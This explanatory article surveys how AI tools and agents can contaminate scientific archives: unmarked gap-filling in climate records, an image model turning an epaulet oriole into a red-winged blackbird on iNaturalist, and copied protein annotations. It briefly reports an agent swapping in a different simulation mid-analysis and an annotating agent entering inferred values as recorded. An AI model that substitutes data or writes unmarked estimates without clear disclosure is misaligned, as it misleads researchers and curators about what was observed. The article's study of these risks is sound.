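# Keeping AI agents from contaminating shared scientific archives

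## What scientific archives hold and how a record becomes contaminated

An observation archive is a shared, lasting store of measurements and other records of observations that other people reuse as evidence. Weather services archive station temperatures, molecular biologists archive DNA sequences, astronomers archive images of the sky, and naturalists send photographs of birds and insects to wildlife databases. Most users of an archive had no part in making the observations. Someone using old temperature records, for example, cannot reread the thermometer and depends on the stored number matching the original reading.

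An archive is contaminated when it contains values, images or labels that nobody observed, or that someone altered, and that a user would mistake for observations. The problem is older than artificial intelligence. *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Pop, Attwood and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of enzymes that were mislabelled in the 1990s and stayed mislabelled for more than twenty years. AI agents can now write to archives too. These are language-model systems that carry out tasks by calling tools, including tools that write to files and databases.

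Pop and colleagues distinguish archives from knowledgebases. An archive preserves data, and the depositor's interpretation of them, as people understood them at deposit. Their example is GenBank, the American public collection of DNA sequences. Its curators, who check, correct and release records, look for errors only at submission. A knowledgebase summarises what researchers in a field currently believe, and its curators revise it continually. Many collections fall in between. In a pure archive, nobody is responsible for rechecking records, so a false value that passes the submission check can stay until a user happens to notice it. That check is also becoming less thorough, because there are now too many deposits for people to inspect each one by hand, and archives often run only the automated tests that finish quickly.

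### One temperature reading, from the thermometer to the global average

Suppose a weather station records a maximum temperature of 21.4 °C on 3 May. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) collects readings like this from around the world in its Global Historical Climatology Network. NOAA's *Readme File for Daily Global Historical Climatology Network (GHCN-Daily)* describes the layout of the daily file, which stores the reading as the integer 214 because temperatures are in tenths of a degree. Three single-character codes follow the value. The first describes the measurement. H, for example, means that the maximum is the highest of the hourly readings. The second gives the result of the quality checks, where O marks a value far outside the station's usual climate, S marks one that disagrees with surrounding stations, and a blank means that the value failed no check.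 The third gives the source. If the station sent no reading that day, the file has −9999, an impossible temperature, in place of the value.

The raw series can mislead even when every reading in it is accurate, because over the decades staff move stations, change instruments and alter how they observe. NOAA's *USHCN Version 2.5 Transition* gives these changes as the reasons for correcting the American records. The correcting software compares each station's monthly temperatures with those of its neighbours. If the difference jumps in some month and stays at the new level, and the neighbours show no jump, the program uses the average size of the jump as the correction, as NOAA's *Global Historical Climatology Network Monthly* describes.

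NOAA's *Global Historical Climatology Network* (2019) describes three separate monthly files. The first holds quality-checked means without correction, and the second holds the corrected means. The third, which covers only 1961 to 2010, also holds estimates for missing months, each flagged E for "estimated". A user who wants uncorrected measurements can use the first file alone.

In the last step, NOAA (2026) produces the global average by combining the land stations with sea surface temperatures on a grid and filling the empty cells. It recalculates the whole series back to 1850 every month. Since the January 2026 analysis, neural networks have filled the cells both on land and at sea. These networks are built only to estimate missing values and are not language-model agents. Their output is a derived product, a dataset computed from observations and published separately from them, so filling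 an empty patch of the Arctic does not change the −9999 in the station file.

Agents don't read the thermometer, but language models can now write to the record at later steps. At the Dutch weather service, van der Schee, Whan and colleagues (2026), in *Using Multimodal LLMs for Digitising Handwritten Climate Records*, use models that accept images to transcribe old paper registers. The team discards any output that breaks the physical relations between weather variables. Up to 97 per cent of the remaining values are correct, so at best about three in a hundred are wrong, and they look just like the correct ones. Further along, an agent that can run code can correct values or fill gaps in any file it has permission to change. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026) reports that agents already share one laboratory's notebook with its staff. At the end of the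 chain, prototype agents search climate archives, run simulations and draft analyses (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026, *From FAIR to AWARE*). None of these projects has an agent writing to NOAA's station files.

### Depositing, cleaning, gap-filling and annotating

Depositing means adding a new record, and access is easy to get. The *zenodo api* file on skills.sh, a set of instructions that a user can give to an agent, explains how to get a token with write permission for Zenodo, the general research repository run by the European physics laboratory CERN. In October 2025, CERN began a two-year project to add AI to the curation tools and deposit pages of the EU's collection on Zenodo. A deposit contaminates the archive when an agent uploads simulated or generated data under a description that a reader would take to mean the data were measured.

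Cleaning means correcting or removing values that look wrong. Some are errors, such as a maximum of 214 °C that has lost its decimal point. But a real heatwave looks wrong too, and an agent that changes the 3 May reading from 34 °C to something nearer the seasonal norm puts a temperature in the file that no thermometer measured.

Gap-filling, or imputation, replaces a missing value with an estimate made from other data. The agent averages the neighbouring stations, gets 20.7 °C, and writes 207 in place of −9999. If it also copies the flags from the day before, nothing in the file distinguishes the estimate from a reading. Agents sometimes substitute data from another source instead. In one of 28 incidents that Kuznetsov and colleagues catalogued from their own group's agents, an agent lost access to a climate simulation partway through an analysis and used a different model configuration.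 It logged the swap correctly, but only someone who read the log would have known about it.

An annotation is a label attached to a primary record, such as a gene's function or the tissue a sample came from. An annotating agent contaminates an archive when it enters a plausible label that the record does not support. In *Automated Standardization of Legacy Biomedical Metadata Using an Ontology-Constrained LLM Agent*, Hardi, O'Connor and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this with an agent that rewrites the descriptions of old records to fit a current standard. Its instructions are to supply no missing details and to leave a field empty when it finds no valid value. On 839 records, 93 per cent of the values it entered matched an expert's, and it recovered 85 per cent of the values it should have. For a model with only a prompt and no live access to the standard, the figures were 56 and 51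 per cent. Unconstrained language models tend to produce labels outside the standard vocabulary, as *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) also notes.

Even with those instructions, it can be hard to keep inferences separate from recorded facts. In one worked example, the old record has only "NovaSeq", a family of sequencing machines, and the agent enters "NovaSeq 6000" because the reagent kit points to that model. The inference is probably right, but a reader would expect the new field to contain something the laboratory wrote down.

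### Measurement error, declared synthetic data and fraud

A reading that is 0.3 degrees too high contains a measurement error, but it is still an observation. Someone can estimate the error by testing the instrument and comparing it with nearby ones, and averaging over many stations reduces random errors of this kind.

Errors in language models' estimates do not necessarily cancel when many estimates are averaged. In *Who Warmed the Archives?*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) gave six models from six companies 702 passages about the weather, mostly German and dated between 1500 and 2000, and asked for a temperature index from −3 (cold) to +3 (warm). They then compared the results with the index that historical climatologists had assigned. All six models gave estimates that were too cold before 1800 and too warm after, with the bias rising by 0.13 to 0.34 index points per century. The year accounts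 for only about 1 to 5 per cent of the variation in the errors, so the effect on any one passage is small. Averaging many passages cancels the random errors but leaves this trend, which looks like a warming climate. The study tested the models on passages whose index was already known, but the same estimates would contaminate an archive if they were added without being labelled as model output.

Model-generated data do not contaminate an archive if they are labelled. *Structured dataset of reported cloud seeding activities in the United States (2000–2025)* (2025) presents data that OpenAI's o4-mini extracted from 836 NOAA reports, and the dataset is public on Zenodo. The paper names the model and reports the accuracy that human checkers found, 94.72 per cent, so a user knows to expect an error in roughly one field in nineteen. Pop and colleagues praise InterPro, a database of protein families,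 for prominently flagging its model-written summaries. Data like these become contamination only when someone copies them into another table without the description.

Contamination, unlike fraud, does not require an intention to deceive. Zenodo's policy, *What is your usage policy for generative AI for depositors?*, forbids depositors from presenting AI-made results as real observations, allows synthetic data with a documented method, and holds depositors responsible for their data whatever tool made it. But a researcher may not know that an agent filled forty gaps in the data before the upload. Zenodo expects depositors to disclose substantive AI use but does not treat non-disclosure alone as grounds for removal, so such a file could well stay up.

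### Why an unmarked estimate is worse than a gap

A gap in a record is at least accurate, because nobody has a reading for that day. Filling the gap with an estimate does little harm if the estimate is marked, because users can remove it. Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Canadian Homogenized Surface Air Temperature (CanHomT) Version 4* marks every infilled temperature with the letter I. The agency also publishes a version without infilling, since some users build global datasets and want their sources to be consistent. If the agency removed the letter and withdrew the second version, users could no longer separate the measurements from the estimates.

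Users will also count the estimate as separate evidence. Suppose ten stations cover a region, four fail to report, and an agent gives each of the four the average of the other six. The regional average does not change, but the usual formula for its standard error, s/√n, now uses n = 10 instead of 6, and the spread s shrinks because four of the values equal the mean. Together, these changes cut the standard error to 1/√3, or 58 per cent, of what it should be with six readings. More careful methods avoid shrinking the spread, but there are still only six measurements.

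The archive's checks are poorly suited to catching this. Several of NOAA's tests flag values that disagree with surrounding stations, but an estimate computed from those stations will almost always agree with them. The software can then use the estimate as neighbouring data when it corrects another station.

### Provenance, quality flags and evidence codes

Provenance is the record of a value's source, the method and software version that produced it, and who or what wrote it. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which describes an open-source AI research assistant, treats provenance as a matter of where a file came from and whether someone could obtain it again. Pop and colleagues also want the provenance of an estimate to include the data points that went into it, so that a curator who later finds one of them to be false can withdraw the estimate too. Biological archives rely on depositors to supply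 provenance and cannot readily verify it. In March 2025, Pop and colleagues knew of no software that could recognise computer-generated data. Practice for agents is even less settled, and *K-Dense BYOK* cites a survey that found no shared scheme for what the record of an agent's run should contain.

A quality flag is a code stored beside a value that marks it as measured, estimated, suspect or corrected. NOAA's E and Canada's I are both quality flags. A flag can distinguish only the cases its designers gave separate codes, and sometimes it fails to distinguish even those. In a July 2014 entry in its change log, NOAA (2015) acknowledged that the E in its American station series marked both months that never had a reading and months whose readings the correction software had removed. The agency had meant to distinguish the two, but conventional software, with no AI involved, caused them to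 share a flag. A user could drop every estimate but could not tell from the flag where a real reading had once existed.

An evidence code records whether an annotation rests on an experiment, a computation or a curator's judgment. GenBank and UniProt, a large protein database, both use such codes. The codes matter because experiments support so few of the annotations. Pop and colleagues cite a 2017 count of the 214,000 UniProt proteins with a unique enzyme number, in which only about 7,000 of the numbers had experimental support and software had assigned the rest. They consider it unclear whether people who build training sets for new annotation software routinely check the codes.

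### Synthetic data in general repositories

Nobody has measured how much unlabelled synthetic data sits in observation archives. The nearest evidence comes from general repositories, which accept data of every kind. In *We Need Improved Data Curation and Attribution in AI for Scientific Discovery*, Graziani, Foncubierta and colleagues (2025) put the synthetic share in January 2025 at 1.84 per cent on Zenodo and 0.46 per cent on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. By 24 January, users had already uploaded half as many bytes of synthetic data to Hugging Face as in the whole of 2024.

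The percentages are uncertain because most datasets had no exact tag, so Graziani and colleagues searched for words such as "synthetic" and "ai-generated". On Zenodo, the count changed depending on whether the search covered titles and descriptions or only the depositors' keywords. They think the true share is higher, but their word list also included "simulated data", which covers ordinary physics simulations that involve no generative AI, so the search may also have counted some datasets it shouldn't have.

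Once generated data are in an archive, separating them from real data would be hard. Graziani and colleagues trained classifiers to tell real samples from generated ones. The classifiers scored 65.9 per cent on scientific text, 78.8 on molecules, 83.8 on gene activity in single cells and 85.5 on infrared spectra, where guessing would score 50. They learned from correctly labelled examples of both kinds, which a curator facing an undocumented deposit would not have.

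## AI-edited bird photographs in eBird and iNaturalist

iNaturalist is a website and app where anyone can post a photograph or sound recording of a wild organism, with its place and date, for other users to identify. Birdwatchers use eBird to submit checklists of the birds they have seen, and the photographs they attach go into the Macaulay Library, an archive at the Cornell Lab of Ornithology. On both sites a photograph is evidence that a species was in a certain place on a certain day. *iNaturalist accelerates biodiversity research*, a review of published studies, found that research use of the site's data had grown tenfold in five years, mainly in work on where species live and how their ranges shift. One false record can matter a great deal in such work, because a single photograph may be the only evidence that a species has reached a new country.

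### An oriole that became a blackbird

An iNaturalist user posted a picture from central Brazil that showed a red-winged blackbird, a common North American species. Nobody had recorded it in that part of Brazil before, according to The Next Web's *A rare bird appeared in Brazil. AI had put it there*. The photographed bird was an epaulet oriole, which is common there. The oriole is black with a yellow shoulder patch, while the male red-winged blackbird's patch is red. The photographer had not meant to deceive anyone, but had asked an AI tool to make the picture "look better" or, according to Digital Camera World's *Wildlife photographers' "obsession" with image quality could be detrimental to birding research*, to "improve this photo". Ryan's *The Creatures Born From Code* reports that staff recognised the oriole when they rechecked the record, and the site hid the image.

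Alexander Lees, an ecologist at Manchester Metropolitan University, published the case in July 2026 with colleagues from iNaturalist and the Macaulay Library. Their letter in *Nature Ecology & Evolution*, *Citizen science platforms must mitigate against the threat of generative AI*, also reproduces the effect, and eBird reprints the figure with its prompts. Lees and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 a genuine Macaulay Library photograph of an epaulet oriole in Amazonian Brazil, with the prompt "make this look better". Gemini returned a bird that almost perfectly resembled a red-winged blackbird, which belongs to a different genus. They expected the image to fool both expert ornithologists and image-recognition software.

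They also asked Gemini for a red-winged blackbird using only a written description, which specified the branch, the blue sky and a 500 mm lens. The only oddity they found was a tail that seemed to have fewer than the usual twelve feathers. Each demonstration in the figure is a single image, so it shows that the swap can happen with an innocent request, but not how often it does.

### How an image model replaces one species with another

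Conventional software brightens a photograph by applying a rule to the existing pixels, while a generative model makes a new picture guided by the photograph and the instruction. This is the main point of Guokr's *“国家级新纪录”，竟是AI修出来的鸟图* (2026), a Chinese article on AI retouching. A person removing a leaf from in front of a warbler leaves the rest of the bird alone, but a model given the same task redraws the bird too, without first identifying the species and then filling in what it should look like.

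Sharp detail in a photograph limits what the model can plausibly draw. Many feather patterns would fit a blurred area, though, and the model draws one that resembles its training pictures. Those pictures are unevenly spread across species. North American photographers take a great many pictures of red-winged blackbirds, which are numerous, conspicuous and unafraid of people. Far fewer photographs exist of epaulet orioles, which live in South American lowland forest. Captions in the training data may also be as vague as "birds feeding", with no species or place. The model therefore typically turns a blurred black bird with a bright shoulder into a red-winged blackbird, and nothing in the process rules out that species when the photograph was taken in Brazil, where it doesn't live.

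Guokr reports that Lees and colleagues also suggest this imbalance as the cause. This is an inference from how such models work, since nobody has traced this particular error through Gemini. The sharpened picture also misleads identifiers by removing the blur that would have shown them how little detail the camera captured.

The same thing happens with other birds and other software. Guokr gave two unnamed tools a distant photograph of a black kite, taken from behind at an angle that hid its head, and asked for a clearer picture. Both tools added a head that faced the viewer, as if the bird were showing its underside, but kept the pattern of the back on the wings. One tool gave a sooty-headed bulbul, whose eyes are dark brown, a yellow iris, and another gave it a red one. Naming the species in the prompt made the eye more accurate, but the tool then extended the red patch under the tail down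 to the legs.

Stephen Menzie had found similar errors two years earlier, in British Birds' *AI-generated images and their impact on birding* (2024). Menzie cropped the wingtip off a photograph of a European honey-buzzard and asked Adobe Photoshop to extend the picture. One of the three results had an additional long wing feather, which made the wing look like that of another species, the crested honey-buzzard. In another test, Menzie had Photoshop remove a rock that hid the lower half of a black redstart. The software drew the feathers under the tail without their normal red. The bird would still be identified as the right species, so checking the identification would not reveal the error. But a researcher using online photographs to study how much red these birds have could mistake it for an unusual individual, or even an undescribed subspecies.

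### Why a count of flagged images says little

Lees and colleagues found several hundred suspect images across the Macaulay Library, iNaturalist and the Brazilian site WikiAves. According to The Next Web, iNaturalist users had flagged about 1,400 of the site's more than 610 million images, or roughly two per million, as AI-made or AI-altered. They had flagged about 600 of those as fully generated.

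The number of flags depends on how many such images exist and what fraction of them people notice, and nobody knows that fraction. Assuming every flag is correct, iNaturalist holds about 2,800 of these images if users catch half of them, and 140,000 if they catch one in a hundred. Even the larger number would be only about one image in 4,400. *Can AI Ruin Something as Innocent as Birdwatching?* (Hawking, 2026) quotes the letter's concession that "some or even many such images may go undetected".

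The fraction is probably low. In *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy*, a thread on iNaturalist's forum, participants point out that the flag is new, that many users may not know about it, and that people mostly catch the crude images. They also suspect that identifiers take a second look mainly when a species is out of range. The Brazilian blackbird would have been a remarkable first. If the software had instead turned a scarce local bird into a common local one, the record would have looked ordinary and probably passed.

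Other participants are less worried. One notes that flags for copyright infringement far outnumber AI flags, by 422 pages to 12 on another user's count, and argues that stealing a photograph is still much easier than generating one. That may be right, but the AI count is less complete because a reverse image search can't find an earlier copy of a newly generated picture, as it can for a stolen photograph. One user gave Gemini an out-of-focus photograph of a jumping spider and asked for a new image based on it. The result had convincing blur and sensor noise, so looking too good to be true is no longer a reliable sign of a fake. The same user proposed that staff upload a few generated images from test accounts and count how many of them reviewers catch. The later section on auditing discusses this method.

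Flags are also an unreliable measure of how common each kind of problem is. Ryan reports that Lees thinks retouched photographs are probably much more common than wholly invented ones, yet more than 40 per cent of the flagged images are marked as fully generated. Wholly invented images are probably overrepresented because they are easier to spot, and iNaturalist also directs users to a different procedure for edited photographs.

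### The eBird and Macaulay Library policy

eBird applies one standard to all media, whatever software the contributor used: a photograph must faithfully show the organism and its surroundings as they were. Contributors may crop and straighten, correct exposure and colour within natural limits, remove sensor dust, and combine several exposures. They may sharpen and reduce noise moderately. They may use AI noise reduction only at very low levels that invent no new detail.

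The policy forbids generative fill, AI "enhance" features, and asking a chatbot to improve a picture. It also forbids replacing the sky or removing anything from the scene, even a branch across the bird. In 2024 Menzie suspected that nearly everyone would accept the removal of a small branch, though the same article recommended that photographers declare their edits. eBird's stricter rule makes sense given the redstart, because software that removes an object has to invent whatever was behind it. A contributor with only a bad photograph should upload it as it is, and one with no photograph should write a description or use a sketch made at the time. The rule for sound recordings is stricter still and bars all noise reduction, because it can erase the features that identify a call.

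Curators and reviewers enforce the policy with two tags. "Over-edited" is for a real photograph or recording that someone has processed too far, for example by enlarging a small picture with AI. The file stays public and searchable, with the tag beside it as a warning, like the quality flags on climate data. "Artificial" is for media that are largely AI-generated, or so heavily edited that they no longer reliably depict the subject. These disappear from checklists, searches and species pages, and only the contributor and Cornell Lab staff can see them. The later section on rules of conduct weighs labelling against exclusion.

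A contributor who corrects a single lapse after hearing from a reviewer faces no further consequences. Someone who collects several Artificial tags, or refuses to fix the files, can eventually have all their checklists and media hidden from the public. eBird treats a rare-bird report based on a generated image as a falsified record, and does not tolerate deliberate falsification. Contributors can ask for a second look at a tag they think is wrong.

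### How iNaturalist's rule differs

iNaturalist, in guidance from October 2025, likewise bars generative fill, AI enlargement and the removal of objects. But it accepts AI noise reduction without eBird's condition about very low levels. It also tells users to tolerate the automatic processing in smartphones, which photographers can hardly control, unless the result is clearly inaccurate.

iNaturalist relies on its users for enforcement. If they think editing has made a real photograph misleading, they vote "No" on whether the evidence accurately depicts the organism or scene. If the community agrees, the observation drops to "casual" grade. Australian Photography's *Researchers warn AI could be undermining wildlife photography* explains that such records stay out of the research data that iNaturalist shares with the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, the main international collection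 of species records. iNaturalist's *What should I do if I find an artificially generated image* describes a separate flag for images that are wholly or mostly AI-made. When an image is flagged this way, a placeholder replaces it and the record becomes casual. The site may suspend repeat offenders, usually after a warning.

It is hard to choose between the vote and the flag for the oriole picture. It could get the vote because it began as a real photograph, or the flag because a model redrew the bird. In the forum thread *AI edited vs AI generated images*, a participant who helped set up the system says the flag is for images that did not start out as a photograph of an organism. Yet the site hid the blackbird picture, which is what a flag does. Checking for SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, doesn't settle such cases either, because it reveals that Google's AI was involved but not whether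 it generated or edited the picture. eBird avoids part of this difficulty by asking whether the picture still reliably depicts the bird, however it began.

### Edits that reviewers can miss

One of eBird's examples of AI editing is a photograph of a grasshopper sparrow with food in its bill. An AI enhancement tool removed the food, drew a false lower bill and added a dark stripe beside the throat, which many sparrows have but grasshopper sparrows do not. The changes are visible when the two pictures are side by side, but eBird acknowledges that curators could find the altered one very hard to detect on its own.

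eBird's policy permits some noise reduction, but eBird warns that even the default settings of AI noise reduction are likely to introduce false detail. Its example is a mountain tanager photograph in which the software added false detail to the feathers, beak and perch. A photographer who uses the default settings may therefore break the rule while believing that the edit was routine. iNaturalist permits more editing, which leaves more room for such edits.

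Such tools can invent details, though photographers on iNaturalist's forum dispute this. In *AI Generated or Enhanced Images as "observations"*, one argues that enlargement software only derives new pixels from existing ones, and that no serious photographer would use it if it made things up. An identifier of non-biting midges disagrees. Every vein in a midge's wing has a name and helps to identify the insect, and the identifier has occasionally seen photographs in which made-up veins left the species impossible to determine. eBird's examples support the identifier, and software can add a vein that the insect never had even if it calculates every new pixel from the old ones.

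Sometimes the photographer may not have edited the picture. In the thread *AI edited vs AI generated images*, an identifier of anoles, a group of lizards, describes a series of poor-quality pictures showing stripes that the local species lack. All came from recent Samsung Galaxy phones, and the identifier suspects that the phones' built-in processing adds the stripes. Nobody in the thread tested this by photographing the same lizard with two devices. The identifier names the animal only as far as the picture can support, often just to genus or "lizards", which is sensible whether or not the suspicion is correct.

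Better provenance would help with some of these cases. eBird asks contributors to preserve the metadata that a camera writes into each file, because it may later need them to authenticate images. Lees and colleagues also want platforms to check metadata. But ordinary camera metadata are easy to fake, as users note in *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat*. A newer standard, C2PA, attaches a signed history to the file so that later tampering is evident. The major image generators and some recent phones support it, but according to one participant, iNaturalist's upload process strips that history out. Another proposal would require contributors to upload the unaltered original with any enhanced version. Opponents object that raw camera files are very large, iNaturalist doesn't accept them, and many phones don't save them. Keeping the first ordinary JPEG would take less storage and would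 expose later edits, though not those the phone made itself.

### An invented mantis and a proposed ban

Complete fabrications have also reached iNaturalist. Kris Anderson, an independent mantis specialist, found a picture of a dead leaf mantis that a user claimed to have found in a Malaysian forest. Anderson had never seen a mantis with that head, antennae or body pattern, and concluded that an image generator had made the picture. The site has since removed it, Ryan reports. *Synthetic Species in Practice* (Anderson, 2026) describes it as the second such mantis on the site. The first had plainly impossible anatomy, while the second was plausible enough to get past a non-specialist. Two pictures are too few to establish a trend, but they fit what the forum users found with newer versions of Gemini.

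The first mantis had already prompted *Synthetic Species* (2026), which called on the International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature, which sets the rules for naming animals, to prohibit AI-generated images in taxonomy. A critic in *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat* dismissed the paper as a self-published opinion piece with no study behind it. That is a fair criticism of the paper as evidence of how common such images are, but a single case is enough to prove that a generated animal can enter the archive.

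The ban would bind people who describe and name species, and would not affect uploads to iNaturalist. It also would not stop a determined forger, whose conduct Lees already regards as fraud. It would be most useful against honest mistakes, such as a taxonomist letting software sharpen a photograph of a specimen. Anderson and Lees both think that a fake species could get into the scientific literature, but neither points to a case so far. It happened without AI in the eighteenth century, when Linnaeus listed the Charlton brimstone, a butterfly that turned out to be a common brimstone with spots painted on its wings.

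### What applies to AI agents

People uploaded the oriole and mantis pictures, and no AI agent chose to edit or submit them, so these cases are evidence about image models and the people who use them. Some of this evidence also applies to agents. "Clean up this temperature series" is as vague as "make this look better", and software that favours typical results will do the most damage to unusual observations, such as a real heatwave.

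If a language model corrects three values in a table by retyping the whole table, it generates every number afresh, much as Gemini redrew the whole bird, and any of them could change. The parallel is weaker when an agent writes a short program to make the corrections, because the program leaves the other values alone and anyone can read it.

The photographer in Brazil could not have disclosed the change of species without knowing about it. A researcher may know as little about what an agent did to a data file, so the agent's software would have to save the original file and log each change as it happens. A curator could then compare the original with the edited version, which is how anyone can tell that the grasshopper sparrow's stripe is false.

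## Sequence databases: copied annotations and records curated by AI agents

A wrong label in a sequence database can do more damage than an AI-altered bird photograph, which affects one record. Software labels most new sequences by copying from similar ones already in the database, so one error can spread to thousands of records. A sequence is the order of the chemical units in a DNA molecule or a protein. Laboratories can read sequences far faster than anyone can test what the proteins do. Wood, Jeffryes and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering biological knowledgebases*, count about 253 million proteins in TrEMBL, the part of the UniProt database that software annotates. They put the number of full-time professional curators who read papers for biological databases at 100 to 200 worldwide.

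### How one wrong label spreads

Copying an annotation from one protein to another usually has a sound basis, because proteins with similar sequences tend to share an ancestor and many still do the same job. Kasif and Roberts (2020) give the simplest case in *We need to keep a reproducible trace of facts, predictions, and hypotheses*. If an experiment has established what protein A does, and protein B is 95 per cent identical to A, a biologist can be fairly confident that B does the same, except in proteins where one or two changes are enough to alter the function. The biologist should be less confident if A's own annotation came from a comparison with a third protein. Copying from a copy is known as transitive annotation, and Pop and colleagues think it is common, since software produced most of the annotations in the databases.

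An example with four invented proteins shows how copying can spread a wrong annotation. A laboratory has tested A and found that it oxidises lactate. Software finds that A is the closest match in the database to a new sequence, B, at 50 per cent identity, and labels B a lactate oxidase. This label is wrong, because B acts on a different acid. Then someone deposits C, which is 90 per cent identical to B, and the software copies B's label. The software is right that C has the same function as B, but neither protein oxidises lactate. D then gets its label from C, again at 90 per cent identity. Anyone who looks up D finds a close match with the same label, and would have to trace the label back through C and B to discover that the only experiment was on A, a much more distant protein.

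Suppose a copied label is right nine times in ten when the source label is right, and always wrong when the source is wrong. Starting from correct labels, only 73 per cent are still right after three generations of copying (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73), although each step looks 90 per cent reliable. Copying also multiplies mistakes. If software copies every label to ten new sequences, one wrong first-generation label spreads to ten proteins in the second generation and a hundred in the third. The database then has 111 entries that agree with one another because of a single bad comparison.

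Correcting B alone leaves the other 110 wrong. Kasif and Roberts therefore want each predicted label to record every intermediate protein it came through. A direct link from D to the experiment on A would not be enough, because a later test could disprove B's label and nobody looking at D would know.

*Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* describes how an incorrect database label misled the paper's new labelling program. The program assigned a bacterial enzyme, P94598, to a class of enzymes that use only the helper molecule NADP. It gave this answer a probability of 1, which did not account for errors in the labels it relied on. The database had P94598 in a neighbouring class, whose members can also use a second helper, NAD. The program had relied on the label of a closely related bacterial enzyme, P95544, but the publication cited for P95544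 contradicted that label. Once the researchers corrected it, the program put P94598 in the right class.

Such errors have occurred even in the annotations of well-studied organisms. Kasif and Roberts describe how they corrected the label of *rimO*, a gene in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Because the gene resembled another, *miaB*, it had been labeled as coding for an enzyme that modifies RNA. Experiments later showed that the enzyme modifies a protein in the ribosome, which makes the cell's proteins.

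### How many labels are wrong

Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, checked 7,255 sequences labelled as members of 37 enzyme families. They chose families that biochemists already understood in detail, so they could tell right labels from wrong ones. The sequences came from Swiss-Prot, which people curate by hand, and from three databases that relied mostly on software: TrEMBL, GenBank's protein collection, and KEGG, a database of metabolic pathways.

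Each sequence had to pass four checks. It had to resemble the superfamily, a broad group of related enzymes that may carry out different reactions, and then the family named in its label. It also had to contain the amino acids required for the reaction and score above a cut-off set for that family. A sequence that failed any check counted as mislabelled.

In the three automated databases, average error ranged from 5 to 63 per cent across the six superfamilies. In 10 of the 37 families, more than 80 per cent of the labels were wrong in at least one database. Pop and colleagues overstate this finding by applying the 80 per cent figure to whole superfamilies. Swiss-Prot's error was close to zero for most families, but it listed a soybean protein under the wrong enzyme name even though published experiments had identified the protein's function.

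About 85 per cent of the errors in GenBank's collection were overpredictions, in which the label was more specific than the evidence supported. A sequence might clearly belong to a superfamily but lack good evidence of belonging to the family on its label. In many of these cases, a less specific label would have been correct.

The error rate was also rising. Almost none of the sequences deposited in 1993 were mislabelled, compared with about 40 per cent of those from 2005. Corrections were rare. When Schnoes and colleagues later rechecked 111 of the mislabelled sequences, 107 still had the same annotation, three had a corrected one and one had lost its annotation.

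The method held up well. Published experiments contradicted only 6 of 1,155 verdicts of "mislabelled", and in a blind test on 27 newly characterised proteins, the checks gave the right answer for 26. But these families belong to groups in which similar-looking enzymes do different things, where copying is most likely to fail, so the percentages cannot be generalised to sequence databases as a whole.

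In *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, Rembeza and Engqvist (2021) tested a single class of enzymes in the laboratory. The class, numbered EC 1.1.3.15, covers enzymes that use oxygen to oxidise acids such as lactate and glycolate. They found 1,058 different sequences under that number in the 2017 edition of BRENDA, an enzyme database, but only 17 had experimental or manually curated support. Fourteen of those 17 came from organisms such as plants and animals, although more than 90 per cent of the sequences in the class were bacterial.

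They chose 122 sequences from across the class, had the genes made, and put them into *E. coli* to produce the proteins. Sixty-five of the proteins were soluble, and the team tested each one with six acids. Of the 65 proteins, 24 had the structural unit found in every known enzyme of this class, and 14 of those 24 were active. The other 41 lacked it, and some showed no activity in the test while others behaved unlike the known enzymes. Six, for example, oxidised only one of the acids, whereas the known enzymes accept many. Further tests confirmed four other functions among the mislabelled proteins.

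The estimate that at least 78 per cent of the class is mislabelled extends this result to the sequences without the usual structural unit. These make up about 78 per cent of the class, and the 41 tested proteins represent them. Inactivity alone would be weak evidence, because an inactive protein may have folded badly in *E. coli*. The missing structural unit and the low similarity to any known member make the conclusion much stronger. The true figure could be higher, because some of the remaining sequences have features of other enzyme classes.

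*Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN* reports a similar result from a later annotation program, which did not assign EC 1.1.3.15 to 86 per cent of the 2017 sequences or to 90 per cent of those in a 2019 edition. The paper acknowledges that the labels the program gave instead were not necessarily right.

Rembeza and Engqvist also ran a computational analysis of every enzyme class in BRENDA. Nearly 18 per cent of the sequences resembled no experimentally characterised enzyme of their class, either in overall sequence or in structural units. Their annotations are suspect but not necessarily wrong, because unrelated proteins can carry out the same reaction and so correctly belong to the same class.

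The amount of experimental support is separate from the error rate. In the 2017 count of UniProt proteins with a unique enzyme number, about 7,000 of 214,000, or 3.3 per cent, had experimental evidence. Kasif and Roberts put the share of bacterial gene functions traceable to a published experiment at roughly 1 per cent. Many of the rest may well be correct, but they depend heavily on a few tested proteins. According to Wood and colleagues, 1.2 million experimentally supported annotations in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for gene functions, support more than a billion inferred ones, or over 800 for each experimental annotation.

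All these errors arose without language models. Pop and colleagues quote a 1998 warning that annotation programs were "dangerous because they can currently introduce and propagate mis-annotations". Ordinary spreadsheets have also damaged gene names, as a later section describes. Pop and colleagues think the overall harm to biology has so far been limited, because errors may cancel out or be lost among the good data, and careful researchers run follow-up experiments. But those experiments cost money, and few people have tried to measure the errors systematically.

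Predictions from newer machine-learning programs also need checking. For *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, curators individually reviewed 453 *E. coli* proteins of unknown function to which a program had assigned enzyme numbers. They used evidence unavailable to a program that works only from the sequence. A prediction got the lowest confidence score if experiments had shown that another protein was the only one performing that function, if *E. coli* was known to lack the function, or if the literature pointed to a different function for the protein.

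### Foreign DNA in deposited genomes

Geneticists generally use "contamination" to mean DNA from the wrong organism. Animal tissue also contains bacteria, and a bacterial sample can pick up human DNA from the person handling it. The sequencing machine reads all the DNA in the sample, and the software that joins the fragments can build foreign ones into the genome. The database record then attributes a real sequence to the wrong species.

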